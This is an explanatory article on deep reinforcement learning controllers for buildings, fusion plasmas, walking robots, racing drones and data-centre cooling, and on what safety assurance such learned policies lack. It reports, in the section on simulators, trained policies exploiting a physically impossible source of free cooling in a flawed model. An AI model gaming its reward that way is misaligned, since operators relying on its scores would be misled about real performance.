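# Deep reinforcement learning for real-world control: why it spread and what assurance it lacks

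## Control policies, deep reinforcement learning and assurance

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to control a system. The network receives readings from the system's sensors and outputs an action for its actuators. A scoring rule assigns each result a number, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. Engineers have used this method to produce controllers for walking robots, drones, fusion plasmas and the cooling plants of large buildings, and many of these controllers score well on the measure their designers chose. A good score does not by itself show that a controller will stay safe in service. Engineers disagree about what else is needed to show this, and understanding their disagreement requires some control engineering, a little mathematics and a definition of assurance.

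### Feedback control

A thermostat is a familiar example of feedback control. A sensor measures the temperature of a room, a controller compares it with a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator, here the switch on a heater, acts to reduce the difference, called the error. Because this cycle repeats continuously, the controller doesn't need an exact model of the walls or the weather. If an open window changes the temperature, the controller responds to the resulting error as it would to an error from any other cause.

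Larger plants run many such loops at once. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-storey building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology as its reference plant. One of the building's ten air-handling units supplies six classrooms and an office area. Fans move the air, dampers set how much of it comes from outdoors, and an electronic valve lets hot water into a heating coil. Controllers adjust these parts using readings from temperature, pressure and flow sensors.

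Most of those controllers use the same formula, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

action = Kp × (present error) + Ki × (accumulated past error) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

Åström and Hägglund (2019) describe the proportional term as a reaction to the present error, the integral term as an account of past errors and the derivative term as a straight-line forecast of future ones. A purely proportional controller can leave a room half a degree too warm all afternoon, because a constant small error may produce exactly the cooling that holds the room at that temperature. The integral term keeps growing for as long as the error lasts, so a controller that includes it can settle only once the error is gone. An engineer tunes three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, and often sets Kd to zero because forecasting a noisy signal works badly. Åström and Hägglund's educated guess is that billions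 of control loops go into service each year.

PID loops track setpoints that something else must choose. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) describes the usual division of labour in heating and cooling, in which supervisory control picks setpoints and operating modes every few minutes or hours and local feedback loops track them. In the plant-wide scheme of *Optimal operation and control of heat to power cycles* (2020), the fast feedback layer keeps the plant stable, and the slower supervisory layer searches for the cheapest way to run it.

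One of the baseline controllers in *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning in buildings, combines a proportional-integral loop with a separate rule. Every five minutes, the loop sets the airflow according to how far the room temperature is from its setpoint. The rule adjusts the supply-air temperature setpoint. In the cooling season, it lowers this setpoint by a fixed step while the room is too warm and otherwise lets it rise gradually. Both the airflow and the supply-air setpoint have fixed bounds. An engineer can read the whole controller, including its bounds, in half a page, which helps a good deal in judging whether it is safe.

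A control policy is any rule that maps sensor readings to the actuators' next action or to new setpoints. Thermostats and PID loops are control policies of the conventional kind. An engineer designs such conventional controllers from rules, feedback formulas or an explicit model. Model-predictive control (MPC) is also conventional. It repeatedly optimises a short plan on a model of the plant and carries out only the first step. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish learned policies that tune the gains of an existing PID loop, policies that replace the loop, hybrids with MPC, and policies that generate setpoints and schedules. Where the learned policy sits affects safety, because a policy that only chooses setpoints still acts through the old loops and their bounds, while one that drives the motors directly has no such layer beneath it unless somebody adds one.

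### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning starts from a standard description of a control problem. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment, in the terms of *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. The two interact in steps: the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a reward. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, write the formal version, the Markov decision process, as a list of five parts:

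- the states S, each a full description of the system at one moment (temperatures, stored cooling, the hour of the day);
- the actions A open to the controller;
- the transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- the reward r(s, a), a single number for each step;
- the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

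The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of earlier history. Sensor readings from real plants rarely satisfy it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the examples of wear in a motor and build-up inside a pipe, which change how a system behaves but which sensors may not measure.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onward:

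G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A policy, written π, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. Its value function V(s) is the expected return when the system starts in state s and follows the policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the system starts in state s, takes action a first and then follows the policy. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return. This is an average over possible random outcomes, so a policy can have an excellent expected return and still produce a few terrible outcomes.

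A table could hold all these values if there were only a handful of states. A machine with dozens of continuous sensor readings has far too many states for a table, so deep RL uses a neural network instead. There are two main ways to improve the network.

Value-based training teaches the network to estimate Q. The procedure records each step of experience as a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. For each step, it computes a target equal to the reward received plus γ times the network's highest estimate for the next state. If the network's estimate for the original state and action differs from the target, the procedure adjusts the weights to close part of the gap. Over many passes, the estimates for early decisions come to reflect the later rewards they led to. The controller then takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Finding that action is easy when the choice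 is between one chiller and two, but awkward when the controller can set a valve anywhere between shut and open.

Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy directly instead of using a table of estimates. The network outputs probabilities for actions, the system runs for a while, and the procedure compares the return that followed each action with the return it expected from that state. It then shifts the weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more probable and those with worse results less probable. Returns from single runs vary a lot by luck, so most current methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates values and makes the updates to the first network, the actor, more stable. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, used an actor and a critic to train a simulated delivery vehicle whose policy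 turns 48 range-sensor readings into two wheel speeds.

### A chiller that cools early

Take a chiller that serves a building over three steps, with a reward of minus one for every unit of energy it uses. It can cool the building ahead of need, which takes 3 units in the first step and 1 in each of the next two. Or it can cool as the heat arrives, which takes 2, 2 and 2. With a discount of 0.9 the returns are:

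cooling early: −3 − (0.9 × 1) − (0.81 × 1) = −4.71

cooling as needed: −2 − (0.9 × 2) − (0.81 × 2) = −5.42

Training favours pre-cooling because its return of −4.71 is the higher one. A controller that maximised only the first step's reward would choose the opposite, since −2 is higher than −3. The value function corrects this by accounting for the remaining two steps, which are worth −1.9 after pre-cooling and −3.8 without it. That difference is large enough to outweigh the extra unit lost in the first step.

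The better strategy also depends on the discount factor γ, which an engineer chooses. Pre-cooling has the higher return only if γ + γ² exceeds 1, which requires γ above roughly 0.62. At γ = 0.5, pre-cooling returns −3.75 and cooling as needed returns −3.5, so training would favour cooling as needed.

This sum does not include temperature. The pre-cooled building could drop to 15 °C in the first step or drift up to 30 °C in the third, and its return would still be −4.71. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Imrie and colleagues deducted 10 when their vehicle hit an obstacle and 0.1 for each step it spent in a zone marked unsafe. But a policy can still score higher by committing a violation if it gains more reward elsewhere than the penalty removes. A constrained Markov decision process goes further by maximising the return subject to a cap on total violations. But the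 cap normally applies to the expected total, which is again an average. Both methods require somebody to write down the limit, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them.

Zhao and colleagues tested a fuller version of the chiller problem on a simulated office zone in Brisbane, scored by electricity cost over three hot weekdays. Power was cheap from 11:00 to 16:00 and six times as expensive from 16:00 to 21:00. Without being told to, the trained policy cooled the building at midday and let it warm up during the expensive hours, which saved 5.6% compared with a fixed setpoint of 24 °C. An engineer's hand-tuned rule (22 °C in the cheap hours, 25 °C in the expensive ones) saved 12.0%. This was one simulated zone and two training runs, so it is weak evidence about deep RL in general, but it does show that a policy can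 learn the right general strategy and still save less than a simple timed rule.

### Where the experience comes from

All of this training consumes experience, and engineers have three places to get it.

A simulator is the easiest source of training data, because it can produce practically unlimited data and a bad action breaks nothing. In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues thought good simulators were rare for real systems, and listed data-centre cooling among the plants too complex to model properly. For small plants at least, this has since become easier. Zhao and colleagues built their simulators from an open library of building components and trained each policy on a laptop in 9 to 25 minutes. The weakness of a simulator is that training optimises the policy for the model, including the model's errors. Whenever one of the Brisbane models contained a physically impossible source of free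 cooling, the policy quickly learned to exploit it. Zhao and colleagues caught these errors because they reported how much cooling demand each controller left unmet and how hot the supply became, as well as the energy figure, which on its own would have made the policy look very successful. Engineers call the difference between a simulator and the physical system the reality gap.

Logged data records how a plant ran under its existing controller or human operators. It comes from the real system, and training on it puts nothing at risk. But it covers only the situations they encountered. If they ran the plant well, the log contains few violations of safety limits, so the training procedure gets little information about the conditions where mistakes matter most. The more a new policy differs from the old one, the harder it also is to estimate its performance from logs.

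Training on the live system avoids the reality gap, but every experiment affects real operations, so the policy has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. Learning can also be slow, because a single step can last an hour or more in a slow plant, and there is often only one plant, which rules out running many experiments in parallel.

Engineers mix these sources, for instance by training a policy in a simulator and then fine-tuning it on the machine. They also decide whether the policy keeps learning after deployment. If its weights are fixed from then on, the policy is called frozen, and the network in service is the same one that was tested before deployment. Otherwise, the earlier tests were run on a different version of the network.

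### Assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, based on an explicit argument and evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements in a stated range of conditions. This definition follows the international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), whose final draft describes assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. The standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement that limits both the value of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about that value, under stated conditions and for a stated time. "The cooling controller is safe" is therefore not specific enough, whereas an acceptable claim that could be tested and shown to be wrong is "During occupied hours this summer, with outdoor temperatures up to 38 °C, the room leaves the range of 21 to 25 °C for at most one hour in a thousand."

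An assurance argument therefore has to state four things:

- **the requirement**, in terms precise enough to fail;
- **the operating conditions** under which the requirement is supposed to hold;
- **the evidence**, such as tests, analyses or proofs, together with the reasoning that connects it to the requirement;
- **the remaining risk**, meaning whatever is left after the designers have done what they can.

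The conditions a safety case depends on are easy to neglect. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a widely cited method for building safety cases, uses a definition that ties each one to a given application in a given operating environment. If the controller is moved to another building, the argument has to start again from the new conditions.

Average performance is much weaker. Imrie and colleagues, who adapted the AMLAS method to reinforcement learning, illustrate the difference with a delivery vehicle. They set three requirements: reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The development team tested the trained policy with randomly placed obstacles and goals. A separate verification team, whose plan the developers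 had not seen, repeated those tests and added trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
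| Missions with a collision | no more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

On random starts the policy meets all three requirements. Near the obstacle it misses two of them, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise the training and test plans. The shortfall in goals reached may be luck, since with 250 trials the standard error is about three percentage points. The rise in time spent in unsafe zones is harder to attribute to chance. A bigger weakness in the argument than the failed tests is that the requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, while the tests report an average across missions. Many missions could run past 20 steps even though the average is 15.5. The work was done entirely in simulation, so it illustrates a procedure but supplies no field evidence. It does show that a verifier can find a weakness by choosing where to test when an average over random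 trials has not revealed it.

### Four views and what divides them

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what to install. Some would let a learned policy control the machine directly once it has outperformed the alternatives and passed extensive testing. Others would keep conventional control unless a learned policy outperforms a properly tuned PID loop, rule or MPC scheme by enough to justify being harder for engineers to inspect. A third group would confine learned policies within independent limits, so that the safety argument rests on a separate component, such as a safety filter that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks the dangerous ones. A fourth would keep a learned policy away from hazardous equipment until a mathematical proof covers every condition in the policy's stated range.

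These views differ on four questions. Do gains on a benchmark or in a simulator predict gains in service over the controller that a competent engineer would otherwise have installed? Does a trained policy still work when the sensors, the machine or the weather differ from those in training? How much testing without a serious failure would show that the policy is safe enough, given that serious failures should be rare anyway? And what evidence do regulators and safety standards accept for a network whose weights no engineer wrote?

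## The case for learned policies: machines trained in simulation

The best evidence for letting a learned policy control a machine directly comes from robots, drones and fusion experiments. In these cases, engineers trained the policy in a simulator and then ran it on the hardware with frozen weights. Several of the resulting controllers do things that had been very hard to program by hand. The experiments provide much less evidence about safety, mostly because they were short or because a failure would do little harm.

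### What designers gain

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas hot enough to conduct electricity, away from the walls. According to Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, engineers usually compute coil currents and voltages in advance, then add separate PID loops for the plasma's position and current, designed so that the loops don't disturb each other. Most designs also have an outer loop for the plasma's shape, which needs a running estimate of where the plasma is. This usually works, but each new plasma shape requires substantial design work. With deep RL, the designer writes a reward that describes the shape, and training finds the voltages. Degrave and colleagues describe this as a shift towards "what should be achieved, rather than how".

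Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, give a compact example from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. If d is the distance in centimetres between where part of the plasma is and where it should be, the score is

r = 2 / (1 + 19^(d/8))

A perfect match scores 1, an error of 4 cm about 0.37 and an error of 8 cm 0.1. The team computed separate scores for the plasma's boundary, its magnetic centre and the X-point, where field lines cross at the plasma's edge. They then combined the three so that the worst score counted most. The formula doesn't include any coils or voltages. But it gives a 3 cm error towards the wall the same score as one away from it, so a designer who cares about the difference has to add it to the formula.

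Designers also turn to deep RL when a machine's behaviour is hard to write down. The forces on a walking robot, for example, change abruptly whenever a foot lands, slips or leaves the ground. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) argued that hand-crafted methods could not imitate the agile movements of animals, and that reinforcement learning requires "minimal craftsmanship". That phrase slightly understates the work, since a later controller for the same kind of robot still needed a reward with nine weighted terms and a carefully graded set of practice terrains. Engineers spend less effort on the control law but more on the simulator and the reward.

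The other attraction is that the heavy computation happens before deployment. Subbotin and colleagues trained each controller in under 24 hours on a cluster with 512 processor threads. The finished network turns sensor readings into commands every 250 microseconds, using only a few matrix operations. Aleksei Zolotarev, who runs Next Step Fusion, the Luxembourg company behind the work, told NS Energy that its simulator runs slower than the real plasma. This is acceptable because only training uses the simulator.

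MPC, by contrast, has to solve an optimisation problem at every step while the machine is running. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.8 milliseconds per decision for an RL controller and 15 for an MPC controller, though the two did different jobs and both were fast enough. The difference in speed matters most on machines that need thousands of decisions a second.

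### From simulator to hardware

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. Their work includes most of the standard pipeline.

Training a policy in simulation starts with a fast simulator. Earlier simulators ran on ordinary processors and had to copy their results to a graphics processor for training, which was slow. Rudin and colleagues ran the physics and the training on one graphics processor, with thousands of simulated robots practising in parallel. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven terrain. Earlier learned controllers that could sense the terrain ahead had needed 82 to 120 hours.

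Adding robots helps only up to a point. The experience available for each update of the network is

experience per update = number of robots × steps per robot

If an engineer adds robots but keeps the total number of steps per update fixed, each robot takes fewer steps between updates. Training went badly when each robot took fewer than 25 consecutive steps, or half a second of simulated time, because the method needs several rewards in a row to estimate how good an action was.

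The robots practised on terrain of increasing difficulty, with steps from 5 to 20 cm high and slopes from level to 25 degrees. A robot that walked off its 8-metre square of terrain started its next attempt on a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required went back to an easier one. The policy received the robot's velocities, joint positions, previous actions and 108 measurements of the surrounding ground. It output a target position for each joint, which a conventional feedback controller turned into motor torques.

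The second step is to vary the simulator's physics, a technique called domain randomisation. No simulator has exactly the right friction, weight or motor strength, so the engineer draws some of these values at random during training. If ξ stands for the values drawn, training looks for the policy with the highest

average over ξ of (expected return in a simulator with physics ξ)

The policy usually has no sensor for ξ, so it has to work across the whole range. Rudin and colleagues sampled the friction coefficient uniformly between 0.5 and 1.25 and added as much sensor noise as they had measured on the real robot. They also pushed each simulated robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to one metre per second in each horizontal direction.

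Domain randomisation only helps if the real machine's conditions fall within the range used in training. Training provides no direct evidence about a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, for example, because it lies outside that range. Even within the range, a policy can have a weakness that its average return doesn't reveal. A policy that fell whenever friction was below 0.53 would fail in only about 4% of its training runs, which might hardly lower the average. Randomisation makes policies more robust, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work on any particular floor. Subbotin and colleagues likewise say their plasma controller should be robust within the range they randomise, and they expect it to be less precise outside that range.

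Some parts of a machine are too hard to simulate from first principles. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, and the torque that results from a command depends on what the joint was doing just before. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate neural network on data from the real robot to predict the torques, then put that network inside the simulator. Rudin and colleagues used the same approach, but with a network that has memory. Fusion engineers have a similar problem with power supplies. On the TCV tokamak in Switzerland, a coil's supply could get stuck at zero current if the controller commanded too little voltage as the current changed direction. Degrave and colleagues penalized currents near zero in the reward, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

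A simulator also contains information that no real robot can measure, such as the exact friction under each foot. Engineers use this information to train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, giving it access to the exact state of the simulation. They then train a student policy to imitate the teacher's actions using only a history of readings from sensors the real robot has. This history can often stand in for the missing measurements, because a foot that stops early suggests a step and a foot that slides suggests ice. According to a review, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), the first work to show this for four-legged robots was *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), whose robot crossed rough ground better than robots with conventional optimisation-based controllers did.

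Researchers are still working on the method's drawbacks. *SleepWalking* (2026), on robots that walk without sensing the terrain ahead, points out that this method adds training stages and can restrict the student to behaviour the teacher already had. It is simpler to give the hidden information only to the critic, which never runs on the machine. Subbotin and colleagues found that this made training about twice as fast and gave a higher reward.

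Finally, the engineers run the policy on the hardware without further training, which practitioners call zero-shot transfer. Degrave and colleagues removed the random variation the policy had used to explore during training, so that the same readings always produced the same command. They also compiled the network to always finish within 50 microseconds. Most of the testing before deployment still ran on a model of the machine.

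### Walking robots

Learned policies for four-legged robots improved over several years. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a survey of real-world results by Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), the first policies walked on flat indoor floors without sensing the terrain ahead. Later ones crossed slippery and deformable ground, climbed stairs and jumped gaps. The most mature policies mainly used zero-shot transfer, which means they were trained in simulation and then ran on the real robot without further training. By 2024, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had reported using deep reinforcement learning in their robots, for jobs that include industrial inspection and delivery.

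Rudin and colleagues tested their policy by sending simulated robots across steps and slopes of increasing size at 0.75 metres per second and counting how many got across. They then validated the approach by transferring the policies to a real ANYmal. This is good evidence of capability, and the commercial use is better evidence, since customers don't choose the terrain to suit the robot. A safety argument would need data that success rates on chosen terrain don't provide, such as how often the robot falls per hour of work and what it hits when it does.

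### The Swift racing drone

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) built a drone called Swift and raced it against three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, and the human pilots had a week to practise. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

Swift processes camera images in a perception system separate from its policy. This system, partly learned and partly conventional, estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation. The policy receives 31 numbers and outputs four, which set the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each axis. A PID controller turns these into motor commands. Training rewarded progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and smooth commands, with a penalty of 5 for a crash. It used 100 simulated drones and took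 50 minutes on a workstation.

Instead of randomising the drone's dynamics, Kaufmann and colleagues flew an early version of the policy around the real course for about 50 seconds and recorded the errors in the simulator and the position estimates. They then added models of those errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. In simulated tests with more realistic flight physics or noisier position estimates, a policy trained with domain randomisation could not complete a lap, while Swift's fine-tuned policy finished in every setting. That comparison favours Swift, because only Swift had the real flight data, so they gave the competing methods the same data on sensor errors. All of them improved, but Swift was still the only one that reliably completed the course.

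Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Its hardware gave it some advantages. It took 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. However, the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast.

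The ten losses matter more for safety. Of its 25 races, Swift lost four by colliding with the opponent, four by colliding with a gate and two by being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time even when it was well ahead, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. This trade is reasonable for a racing drone, since a crash means a lost race and perhaps a broken propeller. An operator flying parcels over a street could not accept anything close to that risk, and would need a different reward and much more testing. Swift also had no training in recovering from a crash, and it depended on the course looking as it had during training. Tang and colleagues judged in 2024 that learned racing policies were still less robust than human pilots.

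### Plasma control on TCV

Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, used a single network to drive all 19 of TCV's magnetic control coils. The network takes in about 90 magnetic and current measurements and outputs 19 voltages, 10,000 times a second. Training ran on 5,000 simulators in parallel and usually took one to three days. The team varied the plasma's pressure, current profile and electrical resistance within ranges taken from earlier experiments.

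The discount factor matters here as it did for the chiller. A common estimate of how far ahead a policy effectively plans is

planning horizon = time step / (1 − γ)

With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 10 milliseconds. Subbotin and colleagues had the same horizon, with a time step of 1 millisecond and γ = 0.9. Both policies therefore mostly optimise the immediate future of an experiment that lasts a second or more, which suits a plasma that can become unstable within milliseconds.

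In each experiment a conventional controller first formed the plasma, and the network took over at a preset moment. In the basic test it had to raise the plasma current, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 cm, change its shape and bring the current down for a safe shutdown. The team considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes in the current and 2 cm in the shape reasonable. The root-mean-square errors, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm. Other policies produced several shapes that physicists want to study, with shape errors between 0.65 and 1.6 cm. One held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably do this too, but only with a lot of work on estimators, tuning and coil programming.

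This is strong evidence for the designers' claim about effort, since the team could move to a new shape largely by changing the reward and the starting conditions. The evidence on safety is weaker, because an average error, even one that gives large misses extra weight, doesn't show how close the plasma came to a limit. Degrave and colleagues trained the policy to stay within limits on coil current and plasma stability by ending any simulated run that crossed one and applying a large penalty. A policy trained this way tends to stay within the limits, but nothing in the network prevents it from crossing them on the real machine. They list a formal analysis of the controller's robustness as future work.

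### Newer fusion experiments

Other groups have since applied the method to more machines. Next Step Fusion, with the University of California San Diego and General Atomics, gave policies control of the 18 coils that shape the plasma in DIII-D, which is nearly twice the size of TCV. Each policy worked from raw magnetic readings and replaced both the software that reconstructs the plasma's shape and the PID loops that use the result. To avoid disturbing other groups' experiments, the team could switch a policy on near the end of a discharge (a single run of the tokamak).

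In one early discharge, with more heating than in the policy's reference case, the policy kept the plasma centred but let its outer boundary move significantly closer to the wall. The total current in the shaping coils was 15% lower, and the plasma had swollen. Subbotin and colleagues changed how the simulator treated pressure and trained new policies, which stayed accurate when the heating changed. Over 11 discharges, one of them kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm in most cases. Errors in the vertical position of the X-point were larger, at about 4 cm.

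The team took these statistics from only the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's time in control, to exclude transient effects. That is a sensible way to measure steady accuracy, but a safety case would have to include the transients, because a controller is most likely to lose the plasma during a sudden change. Subbotin and colleagues showed some transients separately, and in these the new policies held the plasma's centre steady while the heating varied and when the operators injected frozen fuel pellets. In his interview, Zolotarev said that the policy survived in different operating modes, but he would not claim a performance improvement before peer review.

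PACMAN, Princeton's system for DIII-D, has attracted attention as an example of artificial intelligence controlling a fusion plasma. SciTechDaily reported in 2026 on its publication in *Nuclear Fusion* and its five experiments. Only one of the five used reinforcement learning to choose actions, according to the technical account by Rothstein and colleagues.

| PACMAN experiment | What the learned model does | What chooses the action |
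|---|---|---|
| Plasma pressure and heat barriers inside the plasma | Chooses heating power | The RL policy, within fixed limits |
| Tearing modes, an instability that damages confinement | Predicts the probability of one | Thresholds that redirect microwave beams |
| Bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Predicts them | A separate existing controller |
| Waves driven by fast particles | Detects them | Proportional control of beam power |
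| Density and rotation profiles | Simplifies the plasma's state | MPC |

SciTechDaily singles out a warning of a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds in advance. A predictor produced that warning, and a simple rule acted on it. The rule switched the first microwave source to suppressing the instability when the predicted probability passed 10%, and the second at 20%. The same laboratory had earlier used deep RL on this problem (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*). Rothstein and colleagues mention four further experiments with PACMAN, two of which used reinforcement learning, so three of the nine experiments used it.

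PACMAN also has safeguards outside the learned models. Its last stage keeps every command within a fixed range and sends nothing if two controllers give conflicting commands. A controller also issues no command when an essential sensor reading is missing or faulty, although Rothstein and colleagues admit that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. PACMAN is therefore better evidence for using learned policies within independent limits than for trusting them on their own.

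A Chinese experiment gives the most useful comparison with conventional control. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control the plasma's height. Of the machine's 251 recent discharges, 95 had ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and loss of vertical control had caused 77% of these disruptions. The team let the policy take over in more than ten discharges. In the seven they present as representative, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm. It was about as accurate as the existing PID controller and put less strain on the control coil.

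The policy was about as accurate as PID and used less effort, a useful but fairly modest benefit. Xing and colleagues also added an integral term outside the network because, without one, a small mismatch between the simulator and the machine can leave a constant error that the network cannot remove. PID controllers have an integral term for the same reason, and Degrave and colleagues had seen such constant errors on TCV. The policy stayed stable while it was in control, but it controlled only part of each discharge, so this result can't be compared with the 38% disruption rate to show that the policy is safer.

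### Which skills reached products

Tang and colleagues sorted published robotics work into six levels of real-world success:

- Level 0: tested only in simulation
- Level 1: tested in limited laboratory conditions
- Level 2: tested in diverse laboratory conditions
- Level 3: tested in real operation under confined conditions
- Level 4: tested in real operation under diverse, representative conditions
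- Level 5: deployed in commercial products

The picture in 2024 was very uneven.

| Skill | Position in 2024, according to Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | In commercial products |
| Two-legged walking | Indoor and some outdoor demonstrations, fewer skills than four-legged robots |
| Drone flight control | Mostly controlled indoor spaces without obstacles |
| Wheeled navigation | Gains in limited real settings, but most commercial systems still conventional |
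| Navigation by camera | Mostly simulation |
| Urban driving | Simulation or strictly confined field tests |

Deep RL reached products sooner in four-legged robots partly because they stay fairly stable even when the controller makes a mistake, while a two-legged robot or a drone can fail catastrophically after a small one. Cheap four-legged robots also let many more laboratories test their ideas on hardware. Tang and colleagues attribute slower adoption in wheeled navigation to learned methods' lack of safety, interpretability and generalisation. Because deep RL reached products first where mistakes are easiest to survive, its commercial record is weak evidence of its safety in machines where a mistake could kill somebody.

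The levels are a limited measure of safety. Tang and colleagues could judge only from the experiments that researchers chose to report, and many of those reports described a single real-world trial. Even Level 5 shows only that a company sells the product, not how often it fails.

Their driving examples show how much protection the early road tests needed. In one, a policy learned to follow a lane by maximising the distance it covered before a safety driver intervened. In another, researchers put a learned cruise-control policy on 100 vehicles to smooth traffic, and limited its commands with hand-set thresholds. A short conference version of the survey, by Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025), still described maturity as varying significantly between applications. The survey's judgement on urban driving dates from 2024 and rests on published research, so it is a poor guide to what car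 makers and robotaxi companies run in 2026.

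## The case for learned policies: cooling plants, factories, roads and power grids

Drone races and plasma experiments last seconds or minutes, but a cooling plant runs continuously for years, so its operator can collect months of evidence about a learned policy and check it against the energy bill. Companies have run learned policies for long periods in data centres and in at least one chemical plant, and several report large savings. In most of these cases, they kept the old controls in place and let staff switch the policy off. The results are good evidence that a learned policy can save energy with these safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe without them.

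### Why plant operators turned to learning

Cooling uses 30–40% of the energy in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, so even a small percentage saving is worth a lot of money. The operator can measure that saving directly, so it can serve as the reward in training.

The existing controls also leave room for improvement. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement in large buildings. A chiller plant makes cold water for the air conditioning, and programmed rules, called the sequence of operations, determine which chillers, pumps and cooling towers run and at what setpoints. The best choice depends on the weather, the demand for cooling and the condition of the equipment. If the cooling towers work harder, they use more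 power but send colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance changes from hour to hour, but the rules at one of the paper's test sites held that water temperature at a fixed setpoint. An engineer could write better rules, but would have to do it again for the next building and revise them as the equipment aged.

Deep RL was expected to do this work from data, and building management systems already record temperatures, flows and power use every few minutes. Luo and colleagues add that, unlike MPC, reinforcement learning doesn't require engineers to build and maintain a detailed physical model of each building.

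### Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended data centre cooling settings for operators to apply. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say that the operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But the operators found that checking and applying the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could achieve similar energy savings without their doing this work. By 2018 it directly controlled cooling in several data centres.

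Every five minutes the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picked the combination predicted to use the least energy among those that satisfied its safety constraints. It sent this choice from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again before carrying it out.

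Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- an estimate of uncertainty, which rules out actions the networks are not confident about;
- two-layer verification, with one check in the cloud and another at the data centre;
- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints;
- automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation;
- a smooth transfer during failover, to prevent sudden changes;
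- constant communication between the cloud and the plant;
- conventional rules as a backup;
- a human override that takes priority over any action of the system.

Only the uncertainty estimate depends on the neural networks. An engineer could inspect and test most of the others without understanding how the networks choose an action, which is the main advantage of putting limits outside a learned policy.

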